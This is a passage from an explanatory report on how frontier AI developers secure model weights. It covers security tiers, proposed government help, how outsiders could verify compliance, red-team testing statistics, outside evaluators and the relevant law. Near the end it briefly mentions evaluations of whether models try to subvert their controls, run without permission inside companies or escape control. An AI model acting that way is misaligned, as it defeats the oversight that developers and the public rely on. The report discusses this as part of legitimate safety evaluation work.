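Even if SL5 isn't achievable, as people usually reply to Greenblatt, SL4 may still be insufficient. If the model needs SL5 and nobody can provide it while serving customers, the developer has to run the model in isolation, delay it, or accept that a determined state may get a copy. Version 3 allows all three options and doesn't require Anthropic to choose one before it has the model.

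### Help from governments

If companies can't reach SL5 alone, governments could do some of the work. Nevo proposes a programme for the United States over two to three years, led by the White House:

| Area | What the government would do | Agencies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Find weaknesses in AI companies' code, replace insecure parts, and develop ways to prove mathematically that critical software is secure | The National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the military research agency DARPA |
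| Hardware | Share anti-tampering technology that it has sometimes kept to itself, fund more secure hardware, and trace where components come from | DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department, among others |
| Staff | Develop background checks for people with sensitive access, which may require changes to employment law | CISA and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency |
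| Buildings | Study, test and then build data centres that meet SL5 | The Defense and Energy Departments |
| Operations | Attack important AI systems every quarter using zero-days, break-ins and insiders' logins, and share intelligence about threats | The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA |

The data centres are the most expensive part. The government would start with small pilots that could run finished models but not train large ones. In an emergency, a company could also move a model there if it discovered after training that the model was too dangerous to keep on its own machines. Full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

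Nevo presents the programme as a way to keep options open, and argues that having the tools ready wouldn't in itself slow anyone down. That is true of developing the tools, but a company would still lose speed once it moved its work into an SL5 building. The programme would therefore help a lot with the feasibility problem and less with the other two. Companies would also need a reason to use the tools, and Nevo leaves open whether the government should require their use, pay for it or let companies decide.

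Anthropic's requests are more modest. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published proposals for regulating frontier developers, written mainly for the US federal government. Developers would have to maintain a security programme that is robust to outsiders and insiders and "scaled to the consequences of compromise". They would describe it to the public in general terms and to a government agency in detail. They would also regularly test their defences for both weights and algorithmic secrets, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. Anthropic also wants governments, as the field matures, to support trials in which their own agencies run or join these tests.

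The proposals would improve on existing law in at least one respect. Developers would have to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whereas California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. But Anthropic doesn't ask for a RAND level, even though it mentions sophisticated state attackers as a threat and its own policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry. An agency could interpret "scaled to the consequences" as requiring SL4 for the most dangerous models, or something much weaker.

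This omission is odd because the company's main objection to SL4 is that its rivals might not adopt it, and a legal requirement would address that. GovAI's reviewers had made a similar point in March, writing that if collective action is the core problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for strong regulation. They acknowledged that the political climate made this difficult.

Karnofsky offers a possible explanation. In his experience, policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than what no developer does yet, and they care a great deal about not slowing the industry. The final version of the EU's code dropped even the SL3 minimum, which fits this explanation. But if companies wait for a law before they build SL4, and lawmakers wait for a company to show that SL4 is practical, neither will act first. Joint tests with government agencies might help,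 because a developer can take part before reaching SL4, and the results would show both sides how far its defences are from stopping a state.

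## How can an outsider tell whether a tier has been met?

No outside body certifies that a developer has met a security tier. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each decide for themselves, and outsiders learn only what the company publishes or lets a reviewer report. Even a reviewer with full access would find it easier to check a list of controls than to confirm an outcome, such as keeping out criminal gangs, because testing an outcome requires someone to attack the system or hear of a theft.

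### What would count as a breach

Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic promised high protection from "most attackers' attempts" to steal its weights. If a gang with no inside help stole a Claude model and posted it online, that alone wouldn't show that Anthropic had missed the standard, because the standard leaves room for some attempts to succeed. An outsider would also need to know how many other attempts had failed, since one success in a thousand would be consistent with the standard but one in three wouldn't.

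Since February 2026 Anthropic has firmly promised only that these protections won't get weaker, which is easier to audit. If Anthropic doubled its cap on outgoing data without adding anything to compensate, anyone who knew the old and new caps could tell that it had broken the promise. Anthropic also commits to keeping its safeguards as a Risk Report describes them, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes. A control that disappeared without mention in the next report could be a breach, though probably only an employee would notice.

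It is hard to think of anything that would violate Google's Security Level 2+. If a Google model reached the cyber threshold and an auditor found no background checks or insider-risk team, that would not in itself show a violation, because Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists these only as measures the level "may include". If a gang then stole the weights, Google could say that it had designed its measures to address that risk but they had failed, or that it had judged a lower level adequate. The clearest violation would be for Google to continue developing the model without ever judging whether its security was adequate.

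Of the three standards, OpenAI's High is the easiest to show a company has broken, because it is a list of requirements. One employee account that opens with only a password would be enough to show a violation, but a theft alone would not.

| Standard | What would show a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 as an outcome | Attackers in scope succeed in a large share of their attempts | Security testers, or Anthropic if it detects the attempts |
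| Anthropic's promise not to weaken ASL-3 | Anthropic loosens a control and doesn't make up for it | Staff or an auditor who knows the old and new settings |
| Google's Security Level 2+ | Google never judged whether the model's security was adequate | Someone with access to Google's internal records |
| OpenAI's High standard | A listed practice is missing | An auditor; for the promised summaries of outside audits, anyone |

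### What a failed attack proves

A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence of good security. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and a government that wants to use a stolen model in secret has good reason not to disclose the theft.

Simulated attacks are better evidence, but it takes many of them to show that a system is secure. Suppose a developer hires testers to imitate RAND's ten-person gang ten times, and the testers fail every time. The gang's true chance of success could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to 5 per cent, the developer would need 59 failures in a row. At up to $1 million for each operation, that could cost up to $59 million.

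Real tests can be more useful than this arithmetic suggests, because the testers learn from each attempt and the company fixes what they find. A single success also reveals a route that works. But testers have to obey the law and their contract, so they can't threaten an engineer's family. A commercial penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to break into its systems, also tends to last weeks rather than months. This makes it closer to an OC2 operation than an OC3 one, so passing it is decent evidence for SL2 and much weaker evidence for SL3.

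### Who decides, and what they publish

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway. This condition could well apply to a decision to go ahead without SL4.

Google leaves the decision to release a model to "the appropriate governance function". It doesn't say who belongs to this body or whether any members are security specialists. Google also assesses at least once a year whether it has followed its framework. At OpenAI, the chief executive or an appointee makes the decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. For the EU's purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks.

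Developers publish a system card or model card with most major releases, but these documents mainly cover what a model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic's Risk Reports include more about security. Anthropic can redact them for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It marks each redaction and aims to give a brief reason, though readers of the August 2026 report still couldn't tell how serious the redacted caveats about its security controls were.

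If a Google model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to share information with governments. It states no similar aim to inform the public.

### Outside checks in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators more access in 2026, but mostly to study the models.

| Check | Main subject | Does it cover theft of the weights? |
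|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Automated AI research | No |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Whether Anthropic followed its own procedures | Only the procedures |
| METR's staff at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Possibly, but not specified |
| Accenture's partnership with Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Not specified |
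| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | No |
| Commercial penetration tests and audits | Computer systems and security processes | If the company includes them |

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research and is redacted so heavily that a reader couldn't judge the overall risk. At least one reviewer would then see each section almost in full, including the one on weight security. Anthropic requires these reviewers to be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities but doesn't mention computer security, so it would have to choose to add that expertise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review of any section at any time, including the security appendix.

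METR has reviewed only the sections on automated research in Anthropic's two 2026 reports, and did so although neither condition had been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer with private access can therefore disagree with Anthropic in public. A similar review of the security appendix would be very useful.

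METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic might cover weight security. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in evaluators who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". ASL-3 is one such commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that a month later Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its findings, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require redactions in certain narrow categories. In separate work, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

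Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly concludes that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These objections are serious when relying on METR for a judgement call, such as whether Anthropic is "highly protected", but they matter less for a factual question, such as whether anyone can copy the weights without a second person's approval.

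Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership in which the consulting company Accenture will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 with four organisations:

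- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and expects to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests of alignment.
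- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Some of this work bears on whether a model could escape OpenAI's control, but none of the four assessors is tasked with finding out whether a person could steal the weights. The assessors also face limits on what they can publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though a board committee will get its full findings. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Many researchers make the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI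 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for an earlier exercise. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns AI agents that might run without permission inside these companies, not theft by people.

That leaves ordinary security testing as the check most likely to involve the weights. OpenAI lists penetration tests, simulated attacks, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification, and says both its own staff and outsiders assess its controls. Google says it tests its infrastructure and improves it based on the results. In these documents, neither company says whether testers try to steal the weights of an unreleased model, and neither promises to publish the test results.

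### What the law adds

California can penalise a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but developers don't always put their tiers in that framework. OpenAI's SB 53 framework is its Frontier Governance Framework, which leaves out the promise to halt development at Critical capability. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer that breaks a promise about a tier therefore doesn't automatically break California law.

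SB 53's ban on false statements reaches further, covering materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk as well as whether it follows its framework. If a developer announced that nobody could access its weights without a colleague's approval, but 50 engineers could skip that step, the statement might break the law even if it appeared in a blog post. However, the law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A prosecutor would also find it much harder to disprove a vague claim, such as "highly protected", than a specific one about who needs approval.

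The possible penalties are larger in the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a Commission request. For a company with revenue of $1 billion, 3 per cent would be $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission can also demand unpublished documents, so it could check a security claim without making the details public.

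Regulators in both places have had these powers for less than a year, so they and the courts have had little time to settle how specific a security promise must be to be enforceable.

### Checking without publishing

Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. If Anthropic published its cap on outgoing data, a thief could work out how slowly to copy the weights to avoid notice. With a list of staff who can bypass a control, a gang would know whom to bribe. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access because some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

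Sharing details with reviewers also creates new targets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March. It also reported that in May someone probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A reviewer with a full list of a developer's weaknesses would be a much more attractive target.

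But secrecy can also hide poor security, and a well-designed system shouldn't depend on it too much. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. AI developers can't disclose quite that much, because alarms and decoys work better when thieves don't know about them. But developers could still reveal a good deal at little risk, such as whether they count a cloud provider's staff as insiders and which class of attacker they have tested against.

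A developer could publish the strength of a test and its result, but not the method. For example, it could say: "An outside team of ten spent four months and $800,000 trying to take our best model's weights, with help from an engineer who had approved access. The team failed but found six serious weaknesses, all of which we have fixed." Readers could compare the test with RAND's OC3 category, and a thief would learn almost nothing. The testers would have to be free to correct the statement if it was wrong.

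Employees can be another check, because they see which controls people actually use. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. An engineer who knew of exceptions to the approval rule could tell the board and raise the concern publicly without describing how to exploit the exceptions.
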